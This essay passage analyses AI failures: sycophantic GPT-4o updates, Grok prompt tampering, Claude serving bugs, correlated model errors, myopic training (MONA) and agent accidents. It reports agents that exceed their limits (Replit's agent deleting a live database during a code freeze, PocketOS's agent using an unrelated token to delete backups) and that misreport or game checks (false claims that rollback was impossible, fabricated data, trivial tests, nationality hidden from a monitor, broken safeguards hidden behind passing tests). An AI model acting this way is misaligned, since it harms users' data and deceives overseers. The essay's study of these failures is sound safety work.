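The counts also mix different kinds of failure. The routine conferences dealt with real signals from the sensors or with changes to the equipment. NORAD kept no records of errors in its computers before June 1980, but its staff guessed that there were two or three a year. That would make three to five in 18 months, yet computer errors caused two of the four conferences of senior officers. The good handling of thousands of sensor signals was therefore very little evidence of how well the system handled computer errors, the type of fault that most often led to a senior conference.

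To test the optimists' claim, researchers would need a record of every error, including the harmless ones. For each error, the record should show which safeguard stopped it, how many safeguards were left and whether chance played a part. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each is meant to stop 90% of the errors that reach it. Out of 10,000 errors, about 1,000 should pass the first safeguard and 100 the second. If 600 of those 1,000 pass the second, the two safeguards probably share a weakness, and the system is less safe than its long history of contained failures suggests.

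Voluntary reports are a poor source for such a record. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found only 22 near misses in one hospital's reporting system for 2020, because most nurses did not follow the rule to report them. Jung (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, found that radiation oncology staff were more likely to report some near misses than others. Automatic logs of rejected orders and halted updates would be better, because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to admit a mistake. They would still miss an error that did no harm only because nothing had activated it, such as the missing counter in Knight's router before 2012.

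## When one update to an AI model reaches every user

Most people who use an AI model don't have a copy of it. Their app sends what they type to the provider's servers, which send back an answer. The provider can therefore change the model for everyone without putting anything on their computers, whereas CrowdStrike had to send a file to each machine.

A model's answers depend on three things the provider controls. *Weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and uses to compute its answers. A *system prompt* is written instructions, for example about tone, that the provider places before every conversation. *Serving code* routes each request to a suitable machine, runs the model there and selects the words of the answer. Changing any of these can change the answers, though the model often keeps the same name. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released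 five major updates to its model GPT-4o within about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Developers who build a model into their own software can sometimes *pin* a version. They name a dated release, and their requests keep going to it until the provider retires it. People who use a consumer app usually cannot do this. They get whatever version the provider currently runs under the name they see. (Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public, but running a large one takes expensive hardware.)

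OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. One update rarely reaches all of them, because ChatGPT offers several models. But a fault that affected 0.8% of them would still reach 9.6 million people, more than the number of computers that crashed in July 2024.

### A more agreeable ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more *sycophantic*. Its answers flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that the answers also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

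OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score the model's answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the problem, since people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them.

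Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results. So did an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and others the old one and compares how they respond. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

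The A/B test was poor evidence because it used some of the same ratings as the training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training produces more flattery, and the A/B test then counts the extra flattery as an improvement. Testing the update on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness because it relied on the same mistaken definition as the rules it checked.

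OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it said quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back before paying users did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

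### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a television channel's name changes, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

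This case differs from the others because the change was deliberate. According to xAI, it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Still, a few lines of text entered at one access point changed what Grok told people all over X. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for an earlier unapproved prompt change.

xAI promised to publish its prompts, block changes that nobody had reviewed and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later Grok was praising Hitler, in some cases without any prompting from users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other code that Grok depended on had brought old instructions back into use. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".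 Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists when they wrote to it.

The old instructions resemble Power Peg, the function that Knight had stopped using but never deleted. Reviewing every edit to the prompt might not have stopped the old instructions from returning, because the change was to code outside the prompt.

xAI staff noticed the offensive posts on the morning of July 8 and began removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused them. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so xAI knew about the problem for part of that time. The company then stopped Grok from posting on X, though people could still talk to it privately, KEYT reported.

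### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025, although nobody had changed the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to separate faults in routing and serving code.

| Fault | Effect | Dates | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Poorer answers | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% of those to the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
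| A wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | August 25 to September 2 | Some of those to three models |
| A latent fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Late August to September 4 or 12, depending on the model | Some of those to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to two other models |

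The routing fault became much worse on August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got many poor answers and most got none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

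In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the calculation, and they wrote a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in the compiler. The symptoms depended on details such as how many requests a chip was processing together, so the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

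Pinning a version would not have protected a developer, because these faults affected requests that named a particular model. Using the same models through another company's cloud did help. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests to Sonnet 4 on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither service had the other two faults. Separate serving systems can therefore limit how far a fault spreads, even when the model weights are identical.

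### How long a fault goes unnoticed

A crashed computer shows a blue screen, and its owner calls for help. But a faulty AI model usually keeps answering in fluent sentences, so an automatic check that the service is running finds nothing wrong. How long it takes to halt the model then depends on how soon someone recognises that its answers are bad.

| Fault | What people saw | Time to halt |
|---|---|---|
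| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Computers that would not start | 78 minutes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler in public posts | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and easy agreement | About 3 days until the new prompt, 5 until the rollback was complete |
| Claude, stray characters | Foreign letters in a few answers | 8 days |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Somewhat worse answers for some users | 30 days |

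The order fits this explanation, but five faults are weak evidence. The faults also differed in urgency, since a chatbot that praises Hitler is more urgent to fix than one that writes slightly worse code. The stray characters show that an obvious error can last for days if few people see it.

An AI fault can also be as obvious as a crash. According to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), Grok sent some users gibberish in August 2026, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite, and xAI acknowledged and fixed the bug. The entry is an AI-generated summary and does not state how long the fault lasted.

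Anthropic received complaints in early August but did not open its investigation until late in the month, because at first it could not distinguish them from the complaints it always gets. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of normal answers and 10% of faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall share of bad ratings rises from 5% to 5.04%. To detect a difference that small, a company needs enough ratings for it to stand out from chance. A common rule of thumb is that the difference should be at least twice its standard error, a measure of how much chance alone would typically move it. With n ratings before the fault and n after it, this requires

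n ≈ 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / (0.0004 / 2)² ≈ 2.4 million

If 16% of answers are faulty, the share of bad ratings rises to 5.8%, and about 6,000 ratings in each group are enough to detect the change. A fault 20 times as common needs only 1/400 as many ratings, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the groups. The 5% and 10% rates are invented, but the same relationship would help explain why negative reports about Claude rose sharply only after August 29. Even then, Anthropic did not immediately connect the reports with the change in traffic.

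### What tests and staged releases can catch

Anthropic released its changes to small groups first, and its engineers tried them by hand. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still finish a test task correctly. The company's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In the formula for staged releases, the chance of catching the fault in the first group was low, so keeping that group small gave little protection.

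OpenAI's release stages were probably too short as well. It moved everyone to the new GPT-4o within about a day but didn't recognise the problem until the third day. A slower release would have affected fewer people only if OpenAI had noticed that the model was flattering its first users, whose ratings looked good.

A/B tests are best at catching faults that users dislike and rate poorly, so they would probably catch an update that made a model often answer in the wrong language. They work badly when users like the fault, or when its harm comes later and outside the conversation. For example, someone who quits a job after encouragement from a chatbot may have given that conversation a thumbs-up.

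Both companies changed their tests afterwards. OpenAI added evaluations for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but they may not resemble the people flattery is most likely to harm. Anthropic began developing more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on the servers customers use, where the routing fault had occurred.

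Rolling back a hosted model is easier than recovering from the CrowdStrike update was, because nobody has to repair computers in person. But a rollback restores only the model. As with the false alert in Hawaii, people who have already read a bad answer may still act on it, and the provider may not know which answers to correct.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of one model can fail together without any update. If ten accountants each independently miss 5% of errors, the others will usually catch an error that one misses. Ten copies of one AI model are much less useful as a check, since they have the same weights and tend to miss the same errors. Their answers can still differ, because models generate text partly at random.

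Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with small open models. They recorded which questions each run got wrong and calculated the correlation, ρ (rho), between runs. It is 0 if one run's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. The number of independent forecasters that N runs are worth is

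N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.5. Runs of different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Part of the correlation came from training. In one family of models, it rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after the models were trained to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. The experiments used two-choice questions about common misconceptions, so they may exaggerate how often models get the same questions wrong.

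Using models from different companies therefore seems a natural safeguard. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Models that had nothing in common and guessed at random among the wrong answers would sometimes agree by chance.

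| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, though no connection between them has been publicly stated.

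Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used an AI model to rank job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected AI model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, which would be a good reason for every employer to reject them.

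That objection applies to the leaderboards too. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so the second is partly a correction of his own earlier work.

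Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real problem, because researchers infer which questions are hard from the models' own failures. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, since any question those models all failed looked difficult, but it returned when they added models from other companies. They could not determine which explanation was right. Flawed questions add to the doubt. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an earlier study of 37 models, found 160 questions that all of them failed and attributed some of the agreement to errors in the test.

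*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions about future events. These correlations also need careful interpretation, because the models were all predicting the same outcomes. Two people who independently gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because each event that happened would make both forecasts too low by the same amount.

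For someone who relies on several models to check each other, the dispute matters less than it seems, because an error they all miss gets through whether it was hard to see or they had learned the same bad habit. The cause does affect the remedy, since adding another company's model helps against a shared habit but not against a problem that is too hard for every available model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave together, because counting companies can overstate how independent the models are.

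Correlated errors also weaken the tests that should catch a bad update. Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same ones. If an update changes both the model that does the work and the copy that checks it, it can introduce the same errors in both, so the copy may not catch them.

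### Central updates also deliver repairs

A provider that updates every user at once can correct a fault as quickly as it can spread one. OpenAI's new prompt reduced the flattery on Sunday night, and users did not have to do anything. If each user had kept a separate copy of GPT-4o, some would probably have kept using the faulty version for months. Pinning has the same drawback, because developers who stay on one version to avoid new faults also keep the faults it already has.

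xAI used a central repair a week after the Hitler posts. When people asked a newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral story that Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that it had adjusted the prompts to stop this. The first fault had left text on the web that caused another one after the faulty instructions were gone, and xAI could correct the new problem for all users at once.

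This is a good reason to keep a fast way to send out repairs, but a weaker reason to send every update that way. A prompt written on a Sunday night gets less testing than an ordinary release, so it should be small and easy to reverse. The GPT-4o update was not urgent, so OpenAI could have tried it on 1% of users for a week with little downside. The trial would have helped only if OpenAI had measured more than whether those users liked the update.

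## What an AI system without long-term goals could do in one step

A faulty chatbot does most of its harm through people who act on its answers. An AI *agent*, a model connected to tools that let it run commands or change files, can do harm directly. Training agents to be myopic, with no long-term goals, could remove a motive to plan against their developers, but a single command could still do harm.

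### What myopic training is meant to remove

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger co-wrote, explains the idea with a button. Pressing it earns an agent 1 point in the current episode and costs it 10 points in the next. If γ is the weight the agent gives to the next episode, pressing is worth

1 − 10γ

A strictly myopic agent has a discount factor γ of 0, so it presses the button. At a γ of 0.9, pressing is worth −8, so the agent doesn't press it. The same is true of any agent with a γ above 0.1.

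Leaving the button alone means giving up something now for a gain later. That looks like ordinary prudence, but deception during training has the same structure. A system with an aim its developers would object to could behave well while they test it, giving up some of what it aims for, and then pursue the aim after they release it. A system that collects money or permissions for later use makes the same kind of trade. An agent that gives no weight to the future has no reason to do either, so the essay argues for agents that reliably press the button.

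Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later ones. An agent trained this way might be useless for long tasks, so an overseer adds a second reward for how helpful the action looks for the rest of the task:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

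The overseer has to give this approval without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can therefore learn long plans that make sense to the overseer, but training does not reward it for learning plans that only it can understand.

The researchers tested this on *multi-step reward hacks*, which work only by combining at least two steps. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

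In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through the summary's tone. The summary was reassuring for a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but for an English applicant with identical finances it stressed how little money was left. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality.

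These results are good evidence that the method can work, but they come from simple settings. Both tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. The benefit also disappeared when they based approval on results. In the loan task, they let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its score as the approval, and the hints about nationality came back.

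### What it leaves

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that simply returned the tests' expected answers. It could also try to mislead the overseer about the current step, because the overseer's approval of that step still counts toward its reward.

A harmful step can also be an honest mistake. *Open Problems with Myopia* imagines an agent that tries to imitate people, sees someone buy paperclips, and wrongly concludes that people want as many paperclips as possible. Myopia does not correct the misunderstanding. The essay expresses hope that myopia will help with an agent's intentions, but no expectation that it will help with the agent's competence.

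Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. One example they give of a natural step is a single request to another computer. But one request can delete a database, and a developer cannot divide it into smaller ones. The computer that receives the request then has to provide the protection, for example by requiring confirmation or keeping the deleted data for a week.

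A drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only plans its overseer understands, so it will miss good plans that the overseer would not have recognised. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. Partly for this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

### Whether such training produces myopic agents

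Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their training method, MONA, guarantees a myopic agent. They note that language models learn by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs. A model might also acquire aims from other parts of its training and pursue them even though MONA never rewarded it for doing so.

*Open Problems with Myopia* raises the possibility that even an agent that cares only about its current episode might act as if it cared about the future. Suppose pressing a button adds 1 to the agent's reward in this episode and subtracts 10 in the next, and the agent expects the agent in the previous episode to have reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it doesn't press, its predecessor probably didn't either, and its total is 0, so it leaves the button alone.

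An agent's uncertainty about which step it is at can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000 expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains by pressing. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell whether its developers are still training it might behave well only because they might be.

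These are thought experiments about agents that reason in unusual ways about copies of themselves, and a coding agent may never do anything of the kind. In February 2026, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined a more practical version, in which a hostile government promises to reward an AI system later in return for help now. The post calls it "worryingly likely" that reward-seeking systems would respond to such distant offers, though one might expect them to care only about the rewards their developers control.

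A myopic agent can also have bad aims. An agent with the short-term aim of never pressing the button would look exactly like one that was planning ahead. The essay notes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic aim, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. According to the essay, such cases are unlikely to matter much in practice, because training would rarely produce such an odd aim.

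All these doubts are about whether myopic training prevents long-term planning. Even if it did so perfectly, an AI system could still cause harm in a single step, as AI agents have already done several times.

### Accidents with AI agents

| Case | Action | Access | Time | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database | The live database, from a development tool | Not reported | Data missing until the owner restored it |
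| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and rebuilt a service's environment | An engineer's permissions, broader than intended | Reportedly a 13-hour interruption | One cost-tracking service in one region |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a database and its backups | A key that allowed deletion | 9 seconds | A 30-hour outage |
| Swedish TV show, October 2026 | Reportedly deleted a finished season | The production server | Not reported | A postponed premiere |

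#### Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of the company SaaStr, was building software with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), it had also ignored an instruction to show him every proposed change first.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary, describes the loss as permanent, but Lemkin's account is the better source. The summary also reports that the agent made up data to hide the error.

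Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) listed the company's changes, which included automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation probably matters most, because it works even when an agent ignores an instruction.

#### Amazon's Kiro

The Financial Times, citing four sources, reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services the previous December. According to PC Gamer's summary, *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, engineers had let the agent fix a problem without supervision, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

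Amazon disputed the story and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It wrote that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon as saying that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It called the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false".

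The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports that Kiro had inherited the permissions of the engineer in charge. These were broader than intended, so the agent's change did not trigger the usual approval by several people. The agent chose a drastic repair, and the permissions allowed it. Both were causes under the but-for test, although Gizmodo quotes Amazon as calling AI's involvement a "coincidence". Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

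#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it found some mismatched log-in details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane.

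To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a digital key that lets a program send commands to another service. It found one elsewhere in PocketOS's system, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. The token was unrelated to the agent's task, but it allowed deletion. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume also contained the latest backups, so the one request deleted those too.

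Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours, and Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a different cause, a misread instruction to clean up unused resources. But the same article quotes a message from the agent saying that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which fits poorly with that explanation. Most of the story comes from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers.

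The agent broke the written safety rules PocketOS had given it, and Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". The case also complicates the claim that damage depends on the access point, not the actor. The token determined how much the agent could delete, but a simpler program would not have searched for a token.

After the deletions, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. These messages read like confessions, but they are poor evidence of why the deletions happened, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost any event. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback was possible, a claim Lemkin could check.

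#### Later reports

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. Both are second-hand press reports, so they deserve less confidence than Amazon's or Crane's statements.

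Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it benefits from a high count, but the famous cases are probably not the only ones.

All of these accidents can be explained without a long-term goal. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a log-in problem, and deletion looked like a way to do it. But nobody has shown that these agents were myopic. The accidents are evidence that an agent can do such damage without a long-term plan, but they don't show that an agent trained with MONA would do it equally often. An overseer who rated each step might well have taught the agent to avoid deleting storage volumes.

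### From automation accidents to AI

The accidents in older automated systems support an argument about AI:

1. Errors that nobody aimed at a target have caused great harm in automated systems.
2. Organisations are giving AI systems similar access.
3. AI systems act faster and more often than people.
4. Therefore AI systems could cause great harm without having any long-term goal.

Many such errors have already happened. In December 2021, for example, an automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable caused a surge of traffic that cut customers off from some cloud services. Fortune (2021) quotes an analyst who said the surge had also disabled the monitoring that Amazon needed to end the outage.

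AI agents do have the kind of access the argument assumes, but it is less certain that they have it on the same scale. Kiro had an engineer's permissions on a live cloud service. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Amazon's internal documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", linked partly to changes made with the help of generative AI. Still, deleting one company's database is a much smaller accident than crashing 8.5 million computers, and none of the agent accidents involved an access point as powerful as CrowdStrike's update channel or Hawaii's alert terminal. The strength of the argument depends heavily on whether organisations connect agents to systems like these.

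Competition gives companies a reason to reduce supervision. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo discuss the concern that lightly supervised AI systems acting on people's behalf gain a speed advantage over more closely supervised competitors. They see this in high-frequency trading, but only to a limited extent, because trading programs can carry out only a narrow range of predefined actions. Knight Capital's router could only send orders to buy or sell shares. A coding agent can run any command its permissions allow, so it can go wrong in many more ways, and an engineer will find it harder to list them all in advance.

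If an undirected error can do great harm through a certain access point, an AI system with the same access can do that harm too, even if it works slowly and acts only once a year. The number of actions affects how often such harm is likely to happen.

#### More actions and fewer errors

The expected number of errors is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate. If a company replaces staff who take 1,000 actions a day with agents that take 1,000 times as many actions at one-hundredth of the error rate, it should expect ten times as many errors a day.

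| | Staff | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected errors a day | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected errors a year | 36.5 | 365 |

The agents make far fewer errors per action than the staff, but the company still has ten times as many errors as before because the number of actions rose 1,000-fold. To keep errors at the old level, the error rate would also have to fall 1,000-fold.

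Most errors are minor, but the rare serious ones increase in proportion to the total. If one error in 1,000 hits a critical system, the staff cause such an accident about once in 27 years and the agents about once in 2.7 years. The company could offset this with a hard limit on damage. If the limit cut the average harm per error to a tenth, total expected harm would be the same as with the staff.

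The average also doesn't show how errors are distributed over time. Suppose the agents are copies of one model and their errors come in groups of 100. The company would still expect 365 errors a year, but they would arrive 100 at a time, about every 100 days. Staff who can easily repair one error a day might not cope with that.

All these numbers are invented, so although the calculation shows that better reliability does not guarantee fewer accidents, it cannot show whether better reliability would reduce accidents among real agents.

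### Objections

#### The known harms had limits

The damage from agents has been small so far. Lemkin got his data back, PocketOS apparently did too, and Kiro disrupted one minor service. The larger accidents in finance, public warning and computer security also ended without a catastrophe.

A few good outcomes don't rule out a high risk, so it is more useful to look at what limited the damage each time. Amazon had already divided its cloud into regions, which would work again. Replit's rollback worked, although its agent reported otherwise. PocketOS's precautions failed because its recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. The limits on the damage came from how people had built the surrounding systems, not from the agents' lack of long-term goals, so a command sent through a powerful enough access point could remove them.

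#### People already have the same access

If an engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption, as Amazon argued in defence of Kiro, then AI may add nothing new in the other cases either. This is right about a single action. A person who sent the PocketOS deletion request would have lost the same data in the same nine seconds, because the time depended on Railway's system, not on the agent's speed.

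But many safeguards rely on people working at human speed. An engineer who wants to delete a live system may mention it to a colleague first. A reviewer can keep up with a few such requests a day, but one who receives hundreds may approve them without reading them. Agents can also use permissions in ways their owners did not expect, as when PocketOS's agent used a token meant for something else.

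Narrower permissions, confirmation by the receiving system and backups in a separate place protect against people's mistakes as well as AI's. An organisation can therefore justify them without settling how dangerous AI is.

#### AI may be more careful

An agent can check for a recent backup before every deletion, even after thousands of deletions, when a tired engineer might skip the check. If agents make far fewer serious errors than people, giving them more work could reduce total harm.

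Nobody seems to have good figures for this comparison. Cyera's 188 cases would be alarming if they came from 10,000 tasks but reassuring if they came from 10 billion, and we can't tell from a list of accidents which number is closer. People's errors are equally hard to count, since an engineer who restores a file within five minutes may never report the mistake.

There is some evidence that AI agents can easily become less careful. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studied agents that keep notes from earlier tasks. When a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agent later acted without confirmation on tasks with much higher stakes. After a legitimate repair to some tests, agents hid broken safeguards behind tests that passed. Nobody was attacking the agents, and each original request was harmless.

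Greater ability did not solve the problem. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. The study shows that an agent's good record on cautious users' tasks may not carry over once another user has told it to hurry. It mostly tested one family of models, in short scenarios designed to bring out harmful effects, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

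#### The worst outcomes may need persistence

Some kinds of harm are hard to do in one step. An attacker may have to break into one system to reach the next, hide from defenders and return after they shut it out. For example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, needed sustained activity by many AI agents. Unlike the accidental deletions, it is therefore poor evidence about what a single action can do.

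This objection refutes a stronger conclusion than the argument supports. The argument is that a system without long-term goals could do great harm, but the very worst harm may well require a system that keeps working toward it and resists being stopped. Myopic training would be valuable if it reliably prevented the worst harm, even though it does not prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS.

However, a myopic agent could start a program that keeps running after the agent's own step has ended. The program would not need a goal to keep running, just as Knight's router kept sending orders without one. The agent would have no reason to stop anyone from shutting the program down, but it would also have no reason to check what the program was doing.
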